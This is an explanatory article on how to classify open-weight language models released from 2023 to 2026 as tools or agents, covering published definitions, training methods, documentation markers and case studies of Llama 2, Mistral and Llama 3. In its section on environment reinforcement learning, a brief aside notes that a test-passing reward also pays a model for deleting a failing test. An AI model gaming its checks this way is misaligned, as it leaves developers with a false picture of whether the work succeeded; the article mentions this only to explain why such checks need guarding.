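# Sorting the open-weight models of 2023 to 2026 into tools and agents

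## What are open-weight models, and what separates a tool from an agent?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has put its trained parameters online for anyone to download. Since 2023, this has become a common way to release language models, which read and write text. Examples include Llama from Meta, Mistral and Mixtral from the French company Mistral AI, and gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in 2025. Chinese developers have released DeepSeek, Qwen (from Alibaba), Kimi (from Moonshot AI) and GLM (from Z.ai). Developers trained some of these models only to answer, some to call on software such as a search engine, and some to carry out tasks with many steps. People tend to call a model that only answers a tool and one that carries out long tasks an agent, but they don't fully agree on how to separate the two.

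### What a download contains

A language model is a very large formula that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its parameters, or weights, are the constants in that formula. Seven billion weights at 16 bits each make a file of about 14 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The code that runs the formula is short and easy to find. Anyone with the weights and this code can run the model with no connection to its maker. They can also retrain it, merge it with another model or compress it for weaker hardware, and pass on the derivative. Makers often keep the training data and training code to themselves, so outsiders depend on what the maker chose to write about training.

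The natural unit to sort is the release, meaning one published set of weights with its own version name, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. A family name like Llama 3 covers many releases.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it, watch how people use it, or switch it off. A company that publishes the weights gives up that control. It can delete the file from its page and withdraw the licence, but the copies on other people's disks keep working, and nobody has a list of them. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) notes that software costs almost nothing to copy, easily crosses borders and can be modified instantly. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, puts more hope in hardware. He proposes chips that need regular permission from a remote licensing body, which could turn a model off by withholding that permission. But the requirement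 would start at clusters capable of 10^18 operations per second, roughly a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips by his reckoning, and a 7-billion-parameter model runs on one consumer graphics card. In practice, nobody can recall the open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

### How developers train a model

Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps to improve a numerical score. Base training uses an enormous body of text, and the score at each position is −log p(next token | the text before it), which training lowers. The resulting base model only continues text. Given an exam question, it may well continue with more exam questions.

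Everything after that is post-training. It usually begins with supervised examples that pair requests with good responses, which the model learns to reproduce under the same next-token score. The examples may be plain questions and answers. They may also be complete records of a person or another model doing a job with software, which the model learns to imitate.

Most developers next train the model on human preferences. Raters see two answers, a and b, to the same prompt x and pick one. The developer fits a scoring function r so that the probability of raters choosing a equals σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning then uses r as the reward, making the model more likely to give high-scoring answers. Some developers skip r and train the model directly on the pairs.

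Reinforcement learning on checkable answers replaces the raters with a test. A sum has a known result, and a program passes or fails its tests, so the reward can be simply 1 or 0. Developers used this method to produce the "reasoning" models, which may write thousands of words of working before they answer. Even so, the model typically writes the whole text without any outside response and is scored once at the end.

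In environment RL something does respond. The model works in a real or simulated setting such as a code repository or a web browser. It issues an action, receives the result, issues another, and the reward depends on how the whole run turned out. For a bug fix the reward might be 1 if all the tests pass at the end. (That reward also pays for deleting the test that fails, so the developer has to guard the check.)

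*Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) describes reinforcement learning as a meaningful step beyond supervised learning towards agency, because the system acts, meets the consequences and adjusts. That seems right when a model is trained in an environment where it can act. It fits preference training much less well, because there the model only gives a single answer and a grader scores it. The use of reinforcement learning is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that a model is an agent.

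### One failing test, handled two ways

Suppose a programmer has a small project in which one of forty tests fails. With a chat model, the programmer copies the error message and the suspect function into a window. The model's reply explains that the function reads the day and month in the wrong order and gives a corrected line. The programmer pastes it in, reruns the tests, and returns with the new error message if one still fails. The programmer makes every change to the project and can ignore the model's advice.

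Now the programmer starts an agent loop, a program around the model that carries out its requests, returns the results and lets it continue. The instruction is one sentence: find and fix the failing test. The loop sends it to the model along with descriptions of three tools, for running a command, reading a file and writing a file. What comes back first is a line like this:

`{"tool": "run_command", "arguments": {"command": "pytest"}}`

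This is a tool call, structured text specifying an action for outside software to perform. The loop detects the format, runs the tests, adds the printed output to the text so far and runs the model again on the extended text. A second call reads the file named in the error message, a third writes the corrected line, and a fourth reruns the tests, all forty of which pass. The model then produces a short summary with no tool call, so the loop stops. The full record of the request, the four calls, their results and the summary is a trajectory. Developers use trajectories as supervised examples and as the runs they reward in environment RL.

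*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a tool call as a response "that triggers a tool to run". The tool runs only if a program reads the response; in a chat window, the same response is only text. The model's weights do not change during the task. The loop keeps the growing text, which carries the work from one step to the next. Because the loop is separate software, users can swap the model inside it. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) traces how this happened with OpenClaw, a very popular open-source agent program. OpenClaw used Anthropic's Claude when it first appeared in November 2025, and by the end of January 2026 it supported a choice of models.

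### Published definitions

The best-known version of the distinction comes from Holden Karnofsky's 2012 *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a research group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the idea to a 2011 discussion between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. In the passage reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, tools and agents both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given the data D. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, while an agent executes A. Karnofsky thought the two steps were separable in nearly all existing software, so programmers could choose the tool version of the second step.

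On this account, the chat model in the example is a tool, and the loop turns it into an agent. But Karnofsky allowed a tool a fixed set of safe, simple actions for collecting data, such as queries to Google, so a model whose only action is calling a search engine might still be a tool. A language model also has no separate "execute" step for a programmer to leave out. It outputs text either way, and whether that text is a report or an action depends on what reads it.

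Critics at the time doubted that the label made an AI much safer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute Karnofsky had criticized, recast the proposal in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* as one for "non-self-modifying planning Oracles". A system administrator commenting under Karnofsky's post described letting scripts act unattended at work once their answers had proved trustworthy, to avoid being interrupted.

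Later authors mostly gave up on a two-way split. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, name four features that add to a system's agency, each a matter of degree:

- underspecification: how far the system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how to reach it;
- directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world with no human in between;
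- goal-directedness: how far it acts as if someone designed or trained it to achieve a quantifiable objective;
- long-term planning: how far its designers built or trained it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to predict far ahead.

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, opens the papers and writes the notes. WebGPT, an early OpenAI system that browsed the web, could to some extent take the topic and do the searching itself. In the failing test example, the loop likewise has more of all four features. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of agentic systems, adopts the four features but declines to define "agent".

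Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, turn the matter into four scales from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. Give limited, intermediate and comprehensive impact the values 1 to 3, do the same for simulated, human-mediated and physical environments, and their efficacy level is the sum minus one, with 0 for a system that can only observe. Goal complexity and generality complete the profile. They rate four systems:

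| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A model with tools scores one point higher than a plain chatbot on three of the scales and the same on the fourth. AlphaGo is an agent in the textbook sense but scores below the chatbot on every scale except autonomy, so total scores would not separate tools from agents. The efficacy scale's three environments also leave out a loop that edits real files, because it has no human in between and touches no physical object.

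In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) proposes that an agent must, at minimum, measurably change its environment, pursue goals through several planned steps, and keep some record of the state of things between interactions. Basic chatbots do not meet this standard. Lassiter and Bent still found no accepted definition in 2026. They quote two company definitions that differ in emphasis. OpenAI emphasizes accomplishing tasks independently, while Anthropic emphasizes a model directing its own process and use of tools.

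All of these definitions describe whole systems in use, but a download contains only weights. A file of weights doesn't change anything around it or keep state between runs, so no release is an agent by Bent's criteria, whatever its maker calls it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that the profile of one underlying model "may vary hugely" with its environment and tools. The weights do, however, carry the effects of training. Of the four features that Chan and colleagues list, directness of impact depends almost entirely on the surrounding program, but they describe long-term planning in terms of what a system was "designed/trained" to do. Makers often describe this kind of training, and rules for sorting releases have to rely on it, even though a user can later run the model in a loop.

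### Why anyone would sort the stock

Some proposals would confine AI to tools, and any such proposal must say which existing models it covers. Aguirre wants governments to block systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and to encourage "Tool AI" instead. A regulator could examine a new model before its release, but existing open-weight models are already out, so a regulator can only decide how the law treats the copies people hold. Too broad a definition of the blocked systems would outlaw ordinary chat models that people around the world already have, while a definition that is too narrow would exempt models that anyone can set to work unattended.

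Aguirre's limit on training computation, 10^27 operations, cannot sort the open-weight models released before he wrote in March 2025, because no model had yet used that much. The classification therefore depends on his test of autonomy. A system has strong autonomy if it can perform many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or "can easily be made to". His scheme for legal liability has a matching exemption for "passive" AI, which must be very limited in its ability to act alone "even under modest modification". Both definitions take into account what somebody could turn the product into, which is right for a downloadable model, but they don't specify how much work counts as easy or modest. Aguirre lists GPT-4 as a system without strong autonomy, even though AutoGPT, an agent loop built around OpenAI's models, had appeared in March 2023. He may do so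 because AutoGPT was unreliable, but in that case the test measures competence as well as autonomy.

In his scheme, the answer affects which rules the developer must follow. He gives GPT-4 as an example of strong generality, and most open-weight chat models would presumably count as general too. A general model with weak autonomy and below-expert ability needs no permission for training. If the model has strong autonomy, the developer must register it, then produce a safety case and pass independent audits before deployment. If it also matches human experts, the requirements include a kill switch that nobody can remove. It is hard to see how a developer could build one into an open-weight model, since anyone who has the weights can edit them.

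Aguirre would not exempt open-weight models from safety criteria, and he says assessors should assume that users will remove any safeguard they can. His "Tool AI" is a broader category than Karnofsky's tool. His examples of it include "competent but narrow and controllable agents", so a model could count as agentic because of its training and still be something he would allow in a suitably restricted system.

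## By what rules can a released model be sorted?

Researchers have sorted agent products, training methods and benchmarks, but hardly ever released weights. The closest attempt comes from a security study, *Same Payload, Different Channel* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026), which split ten open-weight models into two groups to compare them. Syed and Yasaei called a model "agent-native" if its maker advertised tool or agent use as a main aim of post-training in the model card, the descriptive page published with the weights. They called the rest "general". The agent-native group was gpt-oss 20B and 120B, GLM-4.5-Air, GLM-4.6 and Qwen3-Next-80B. The general group was Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, DeepSeek V3, Gemma 3 27B and, with some doubt, Qwen3 235B. Moving Qwen3 235B to the other group changed the gap they were measuring only from 24.2 to 24.0 percentage points.

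Anyone can repeat this test in a few minutes, and it was good enough for a study that needed two groups. But it's a weak basis for sorting every model people have downloaded, because it depends on what a maker chose to advertise. Two of the five agent-native models also scored within the range of the general ones on the study's main measure. The rules below were therefore written for this reference, and they use markers that a reader can check in the maker's documents.

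### Five markers

Marker A is a documented tool-call format. Makers of chat models usually release the weights with a chat template, a short script that formats a conversation like the text the model saw in training. *Tool Use*, a guide to LM Studio, a program for running models on one's own computer, describes the template for Qwen2.5. The template's opening text includes a list of the available tools and instructions to write each call between a pair of tags, with the tool's name and arguments. A format like this shows that the maker expects people to connect the model to software. According to LM Studio, it "usually means" that the maker trained the model for tool use.

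But people other than the maker can also supply a format, so marker A counts only formats that the maker documents. LM Studio writes its own default format into the prompt of any model that lacks one. The documentation for llama.cpp, another program for running models, describes function calling as supported "for all models". It even lists DeepSeek R1 among the models with a native format, with the note that R1 "seems reluctant to call any tools". A missing format is also only weak evidence that a model can't call tools. NVIDIA's *Tool Call Parsing (Dynamo)* explains how to add a custom template when a model can call tools but its default template has no place for them.

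Marker B is training on examples of tool use. Makers describe this training, if they describe it at all, in the post-training part of a technical report. It shows that the model has practised making calls, and the length of the examples matters a great deal. In a single-call example, a customer asks when an order will arrive, the model calls a delivery-date function, and then it answers. LM Studio's main walkthrough works this way and removes the tools once the result is in, so the model has to reply. An example is multi-step if at least one call depends on the result of an earlier call, with no new message from the user in between. The repair of the failing test is multi-step because the model could not write the corrected line before it had read the file. Three calls sent together count as one step because none of them uses another's result.

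*Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) traces the same divide in the programs built around models. Single function calls came first, followed by loops such as ReAct, in which the model alternates between written reasoning and actions. Marker B is misleading when a maker mentions only "multi-turn tool data", because a conversation in which the user asks ten questions and the model makes one call after each is still single-call data.

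Marker C is environment RL. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, give a formal way to tell it from other reinforcement learning. In the ordinary kind, the episode has a length of T = 1, and training maximises the expected value of r(a), the score for the single response a. In environment RL, which they call agentic RL, the model takes an action aₜ at each step t, and the state of the environment changes from sₜ to sₜ₊₁ with probability P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). Training maximises the expected value of

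Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ), summed from t = 0 to T − 1,

where R is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Many of the rewards can be zero, with the only payment at the end.

A "yes" on marker C means that the maker rewarded the model for the outcomes of whole runs. The evidence is usually in the reinforcement learning section of a technical report, which may describe sandboxes, simulated users or a limit on steps per run. Like multi-step B, marker C requires runs long enough for a call to depend on an earlier result. A minimum of T = 2 would be too low because one search followed by one answer would qualify.

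The label "agentic RL" can mislead. Zhang and colleagues cite the rule-based answer checking behind DeepSeek-R1 as an example of a one-step reward. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the same model as an example of agentic RL. A reader has to ignore the label and check whether the model received anything back before its score.

Researchers who study tool use also keep B and C apart. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) divides the field into prompting, supervised tool learning and reward-driven learning, which roughly match A, B and C. Some experimental evidence also suggests that the two kinds of training affect models differently. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) reports a test that gave tools meaningless names, so that a map search became "Tool_c3d8". Versions of a model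 trained on examples kept between 32% and 78% of their original accuracy, depending on the version and the tool. A version trained with reinforcement learning kept 92% and 93% on two of the tools.

Those percentages make reinforcement learning look better than the accuracy scores do. Working back from them gives a starting accuracy of about 82% for the last example-trained version and about 54% for the reinforcement-learning version. After the renaming, the example-trained version scored between 41% and 57%, and the reinforcement-learning version about 50%. The experiment is a reason to record the two kinds of training separately, but it doesn't show that either makes a better agent.

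Marker D is a stated purpose of agent work, which makers normally put near the top of the model card or in the launch announcement. Syed and Yasaei used essentially this test. It shows what the maker wanted people to do with the model, and so probably what the maker worked on. It can mislead because, as Lassiter and Bent point out, even a system that only calls tools may be called an "agent".

Marker E is a reported score on a multi-step agent test. Makers publish these scores in the benchmark tables of model cards and reports, but not every tool-use test qualifies. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) explains that MetaTool tests whether a model recognises that it needs a tool and picks the right one, while τ-bench and τ²-bench test a sequence of interactions in a simulated setting. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) covers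 both simple function calls and longer tasks, so an overall score from it does not show which of the two a model is good at.

A high score on the right kind of test shows that a model can carry out a task of several steps in at least one agent loop, but the choice of loop can greatly affect the score. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), Gemma-4-31B-it succeeded on 46.1% of tasks through a command line, 25.0% through a web browser and 23.4% through a set of ready-made tools. *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway* (2026) adds that a fault in the testing software can look like a failure of the model. Even without such faults, a score measures only ability, and a capable model might do well with little agent training.

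A model's size does not show whether it is a tool or an agent. Syed and Yasaei's agent-native group includes a model with 21 billion parameters, while their general group includes one with 671 billion. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) lists a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 alongside DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 as trained for agentic tasks. Context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once, does not separate the two either, because a maker can extend it without any tool use. According to Sang and colleagues, Alibaba did this for Qwen2.5-1M with synthetic long texts.

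### Three nested rules

Markers A, B and C combine into three rules. The broad rule classifies a release as agentic if it has any of these markers. The middle rule requires multi-step B or C, and the strict rule requires C.

| What the maker's documents establish | Broad rule | Middle rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of A, B or C | tool | tool | tool |
| A, or B with single calls only | agentic | tool | tool |
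| B with multi-step examples, but not C | agentic | agentic | tool |
| C | agentic | agentic | agentic |

The releases that meet each rule are a subset of those that meet the rule before it, so a fully documented release must fall into one of these four rows. Releases in the two middle rows are borderline because their class depends on which rule is applied. A release is also borderline if its maker disclosed too little to settle its class. Markers D and E never decide a class, but where a maker disclosed nothing about training, they can show whether an unsettled release probably leans toward tool or agent.

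The broad rule suits someone who, like Aguirre, worries about what people can easily turn a model into. Its weakness is that free software can connect almost any chat model to tools. In practice, the rule separates models whose makers documented a format or some tool training from models whose makers documented neither.

The middle rule sorts models by whether the maker trained them to continue after a result comes back. An agent loop requires this ability, so the rule is probably the best of the three for most purposes. It also depends on the length of the training examples, a detail makers can easily leave out.

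The strict rule has the clearest meaning. It covers models that their makers optimized for the outcome of whole runs, which is close to the goal-directedness on Chan and colleagues' list. However, a model trained on the trajectories of another that went through environment RL may acquire many of the same habits by imitation, and it would still be classified as a tool under this rule.

### The unit, the date and silence

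The rules apply to releases, not whole families, because makers add new kinds of training from one version to the next. Files that contain the same trained model at different precisions or for different programs count as one release. A base model and the chat model made from it count as two, even if the maker announces them on the same day.

Version names do not reliably identify a model's weights. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, examined 52,227 language models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, and found 148 naming practices. For 40.87% of the changes to weight files, neither the name nor the documentation reflected the change. Their sample consists largely of derivatives of 299 base models, so the big makers' own releases may well be better labelled. If a maker has replaced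 the weights under an unchanged name, the unit being sorted must include the upload date.

The documents also need a cut-off date. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) judged every product in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* as of 31 December 2025. The cut-off here is 5 December 2026. A technical report published months after the weights counts if it describes those weights, but not if it describes the next version. Marker A needs particular care, because a maker can add tool support to a chat template without changing the model.

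The hardest choice is what to do when the documents contain nothing about a marker, which happens often. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scores companies on 100 questions about disclosure, including whether a company reveals every stage of a model's development and whether it names the capabilities it optimized in post-training. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the questions and the set of companies also changed. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, and Mistral AI was in a bottom group that averaged 15. These four companies made many of the releases that most need sorting.

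Outsiders also can't easily check what the makers do disclose. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which presents a training run that anyone can verify step by step, describes the data and methods behind open-weight models as opaque to varying degrees. For nearly all releases, a mark on B or C relies on the maker's own claims.

One option is to treat any training a maker doesn't mention as not having happened, so marker C is "no" if the maker never mentions environment RL. Every release then gets a class, and two people with the same documents should reach the same answer. But candid makers would look more agentic than secretive ones that had done the same training. A company could also move its model into the tool class by writing less about it, which might be attractive if the law treated tools more leniently. *The AI Agent Index* similarly warns that developers could "game" an index through selective disclosure.

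The other option is to treat silence as unknown. Staufer and colleagues do this by writing "None found" where they found no public information and "None" only for confirmed absence. They found nothing for 227 of their 1,350 fields. A maker then gains much less by keeping quiet, but some releases can't be sorted, especially under the strict rule. A documented tool-call format is enough to sort a release under the broad rule, whatever else the maker left out. The strict rule depends only on marker C, so it can't sort a release if the maker doesn't mention C.

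Treating silence as unknown seems the better default, and the later sections do so with one exception. If a maker describes each stage of post-training and none is environment RL, marker C is "no". Few makers would think to list what they didn't do, so without this exception hardly any model could count as a tool under the strict rule.

### An invented release

Suppose a company publishes a model called Larkspur-14B-Chat-v1. The model card documents a tool-call format, so marker A is "yes". The technical report describes 60,000 supervised conversations with tools and prints one, in which the model looks up a customer's orders and uses an order number from the result to request a refund. The second call depends on the first, so marker B is "yes", with multi-step examples.

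The report's only sentence on reinforcement learning says that it "improved mathematics, coding and tool use". The training could have used a grader that scored one call at a time, or long runs in a simulated shop, so marker C is unknown. The company's model card describes Larkspur as a general assistant, so D is "no", and reports a score of 41% on τ²-bench, so E is "yes".

Larkspur is agentic under the broad rule, for which marker A alone would be enough. It is also agentic under the middle rule, because of the refund example. Under the strict rule it is unsettled, although someone who assumes that unmentioned markers are absent would call it a tool. Larkspur is borderline with or without that assumption, and because markers D and E point in opposite directions, they don't make it lean toward tool or agent.

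Small changes in the documentation would alter this result. Without the printed conversation, nobody could tell whether the 60,000 examples were multi-step, and the middle rule would be unsettled too. Suppose instead that a year later the company publishes a paper showing that Larkspur's reinforcement learning took place in a simulated shop, in runs of up to 50 steps, and that the model was rewarded only when the right customer got the refund. The same weights would then be agentic under all three rules and no longer borderline.

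## Are Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and the first Llama 3 tools?

The open-weight chat models of 2023 and early 2024 are easier to sort than Larkspur, because their makers wrote about little except conversation.

### How their makers trained them

Meta released Llama 2-Chat in July 2023 in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes its post-training in unusual detail. Meta started from public instruction data, then collected 27,540 examples of its own, each a prompt with a good answer. Annotators then compared about 1.4 million pairs of answers, and Meta fitted two scoring functions to their choices, one for helpfulness and one for safety. In most of the rounds that followed, the 70B model wrote several answers to each prompt, and Meta trained it and the smaller models on the one with the highest score.

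Meta then added PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with this reward:

R(g | p) = R̃(g | p) − β · D_KL(π(g | p) ‖ π₀(g | p))

Here p is the prompt, g is the model's whole answer, and R̃ is an adjusted score from the two scoring functions. The last term is a penalty that grows as the model π drifts from π₀, its starting version. The model receives nothing between the prompt and the score, so this is reinforcement learning with T = 1, and marker C is "no".

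Meta's comparisons came from dialogues that averaged 3.9 turns, but those turns were exchanges with a person. The closest thing to tool use in the process is a public set of 13,333 comparisons between answers from WebGPT, an early browsing system. Meta lists this set among the data for its scoring functions, but each comparison has a single turn, so the functions learned at most what a well-researched answer looks like.

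Llama 2 fits the other markers of a tool just as clearly. Touvron and colleagues say they never annotated tool use, document no tool-call format, and describe the model as optimized for dialogue. They list as a limitation that their human raters judged only the last reply in a conversation, and suggest that asking a model to complete a task would be more interesting.

Mistral AI disclosed much less. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) say in *Mistral 7B* that they made the first Instruct version by fine-tuning the base model on public instruction datasets, which they do not name. They call the result a "simple and preliminary demonstration". In one of their examples, the model worked as a tool. When asked how to kill a Linux process, it explained the `kill` command, gave `kill 1234` as an example and warned that stopping the wrong process can do damage, but the user still had to type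 the command.

Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2* again presents the model as a quick demonstration. In the catalogue entry *mistralai-Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0-2*, the company lists only changes to the base model, such as a context of 32,000 tokens, up from 8,000. The prompt format reproduced in DeepInfra's *Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2* puts each user message between two markers and has no place for a list of tools.

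Mixtral 8x7B uses only two of eight blocks of weights, called experts, for each token at each layer. This means it takes less compute to run, but it doesn't affect whether the model is a tool or an agent. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) covers the Instruct version's post-training in one sentence, which describes training on supervised examples and then directly on preference pairs. The paper reports a score of 8.30 for this version on MT-Bench, a test of chat answers.

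Meta (2024) announced the first two Llama 3 models that April, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The post-training combined supervised examples, rejection sampling (keeping the best-scoring answer), PPO and direct training on preference pairs, all aimed at "chat use cases". Meta's human evaluation had 1,800 prompts in 12 categories, including brainstorming, summarization and coding, but none required the model to operate software. The announcement mentioned a guide to using Llama 3 with LangChain, a library for connecting language models to other programs. That shows Meta expected people to make such connections, but a guide to a library isn't a tool-call format for the model. In the model card, Meta says the tuned versions are for "assistant-like chat" and reports no agent tests.

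*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's paper from July 2024, provides more direct evidence. Its table of releases has a column for tool use, where both Llama 3 chat models from April have a cross and the Llama 3.1 chat models have a tick.

### The marks

| Release | A: format | B: tool examples | C: environment RL | D: agent purpose | E: agent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B, 13B, 70B | no | no | no | no | no |
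| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | no | unknown | no | no | no |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | no | unknown | unknown | no | no |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct-v0.1 | no | unknown | no | no | no |
| Llama 3 8B and 70B Instruct | no | no | no | no | no |

The five Llama releases are tools under the broad, middle and strict rules. Classifying the three Mistral releases requires an assumption, because the rules treat undisclosed training details as unknown. Nobody outside Mistral AI can tell what was in the datasets for Mistral 7B v0.1 or Mixtral, so the broad and middle rules can't classify either one without an assumption. The company says so little about how it trained Mistral 7B v0.2 that even the strict rule can't classify it.

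The doubt is small, though. A company is unlikely to build a simulated environment for a model it calls a quick demonstration, and Mistral AI listed function calling as a new feature when it released v0.3. Markers D and E also support this conclusion. It seems fair to count all three as tools under every rule, assuming the company's short accounts leave out no tool training.

### Tool use without training

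Touvron and colleagues also report a result that seems to count against this verdict. Under the heading "Tool Use Emergence", they show an exchange in which Llama 2-Chat used a sequence of tools "despite never having been trained to use tools". They say the model inferred what the tools were for and what arguments to give them from the meaning of the words alone.

They also gave the model a calculator and tested it on ASDiv, SVAMP and MAWPS, three sets of short arithmetic problems in words. They compared it with Toolformer, an earlier Meta model that did have tool training. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, had started from GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, and used it to insert possible tool calls into ordinary text. They ran each call and kept it only if

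L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

where L⁺ is the model's prediction error on the following words when it sees the call and its result, L⁻ is the smaller of its errors with no call and with a call but no result, and τ is a threshold. A call survived, in other words, only if its result made the next words easier to predict. Schick and colleagues then trained the model on the text with the surviving calls in place.

| Percentage of problems solved | ASDiv | SVAMP | MAWPS |
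|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 7.5 | 5.2 | 9.9 |
| Toolformer, calls disabled | 14.8 | 6.3 | 15.0 |
| Toolformer with calculator | 40.4 | 29.4 | 44.0 |
| Llama 2-Chat with calculator | 67.1 | 69.2 | 82.4 |

Llama 2-Chat, which wasn't trained to use tools, beat Toolformer, which was, by a wide margin on all three sets. This is decent evidence that Llama 2-Chat could follow a description of a calculator well enough that the calculator didn't hurt its results. It is much weaker evidence that the model was good at using tools, because Touvron and colleagues give no score for Llama 2-Chat without the calculator. Schick and colleagues did run Toolformer with its calls disabled, and found that the calculator added between 23 and 29 percentage points. Touvron and colleagues also don't say which size of model they tested.

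If the calculator test used the largest Llama 2 chat model, the model may have needed little help. In the Llama 3 model card, Meta reports that the 70B Llama 2 chat model solved 57.5% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that usually take several steps, by writing out its working. Most problems in the calculator test are easier. For example, finding how many pens are left when a shop with 48 sells 19 takes one subtraction, which a model might do without the calculator or with a single call to it. Either way, it doesn't have to read a result and decide what to do next.

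The displayed sequence of tools is the more interesting finding because it involves more than one call. Toolformer could not chain tools, which Schick and colleagues attributed to its training data containing no chained calls. Llama 2-Chat had no such data either, yet it chained tools at least once. But a success rate can't be estimated from one displayed example, and Touvron and colleagues may well have picked a good one.

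The comparison exposes a weakness in the broad rule. A release trained like Toolformer would get a "yes" on marker B and count as agentic, while Llama 2-Chat counts as a tool. Anyone using the broad rule to find the models easiest to connect to software would therefore have picked the one that was worse at using a calculator.

### AgentBench

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a better test of untrained ability, came within weeks of Llama 2's release. It put 27 commercial and open models through 1,091 tasks in eight environments. Three environments involved code: a Linux terminal, a database and a large store of linked facts. Three were games: a card game, a guessing puzzle with yes-or-no answers and a simulated household, where a typical instruction was to put a pan on the dining table. The last two were online shopping and general web browsing. Liu and colleagues estimated that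 a problem would take between about 5 turns, for shopping and databases, and about 35, for the household.

The agent used a simple ReAct-style loop, with a thought and an action in each turn. A run could end because the model finished, wrote in the wrong format, chose an action the environment did not allow, or ran out of turns. When the record grew beyond roughly 3,500 tokens, the loop kept the task instruction, dropped the oldest exchanges after it, and notified the model.

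Scores in the easier environments would have swamped the rest in a plain average. Liu and colleagues therefore divided a model's score sᵢ in each environment by the average s̄ᵢ of all the models there:

overall score = (1/8) Σ sᵢ / s̄ᵢ

A model that was average in every environment would score 1. The table gives this overall score and the results from four of the environments. The terminal and household results are success rates, the card game result is a win rate, and the shopping result is a graded reward.

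| Model | Overall | Terminal | Household | Card game | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.01 | 42.4 | 78.0 | 74.5 | 61.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.32 | 32.6 | 16.0 | 33.7 | 64.1 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.78 | 9.7 | 2.0 | 21.3 | 5.6 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0.77 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 26.4 | 25.3 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.34 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 6.9 | 11.6 |

The 70B model completed one of the 50 household tasks (2%), while GPT-4 completed 39. The 70B model also solved 14 of the 144 terminal tasks, so it could sometimes work through a shell. Both of the larger Llama models were well above average at the card game. Liu and colleagues were surprised that 70B did hardly better than 13B, so they reran the experiments and got the same result. They suspected that Meta had trained the larger model on too little text for its size.

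These scores only cover models from the summer of 2023, when Liu and colleagues did not consider even GPT-4 a practically usable agent. But they show that Llama 2, which could use a calculator and, at least once, a chain of tools, still failed at most tasks that required it to keep going.

### Training and ability

Llama 2-Chat had no training as an agent and little ability to act as one, but a model's ability as an agent can improve without such training. Other researchers made Vicuna-13B by training the 13B Llama 2 base model on conversations that people had held with ChatGPT and then shared. It scored 0.93 on AgentBench, ahead of all three of Meta's chat versions. Better chat data had made it a better agent, but ordinary chat data does not affect a release's class under any of the rules.

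The loop that runs the model also affects the results. Across all the models, 64.1% of household runs ended because the model chose an action that the environment did not allow. Anyone with a model's weights can compute the probability it gives to each permitted action and take the most likely one, which would prevent this failure without changing the weights. The model might still choose a bad action, and the fix would not help with the guessing puzzles, where 82.5% of runs hit the turn limit or fell into repetition.

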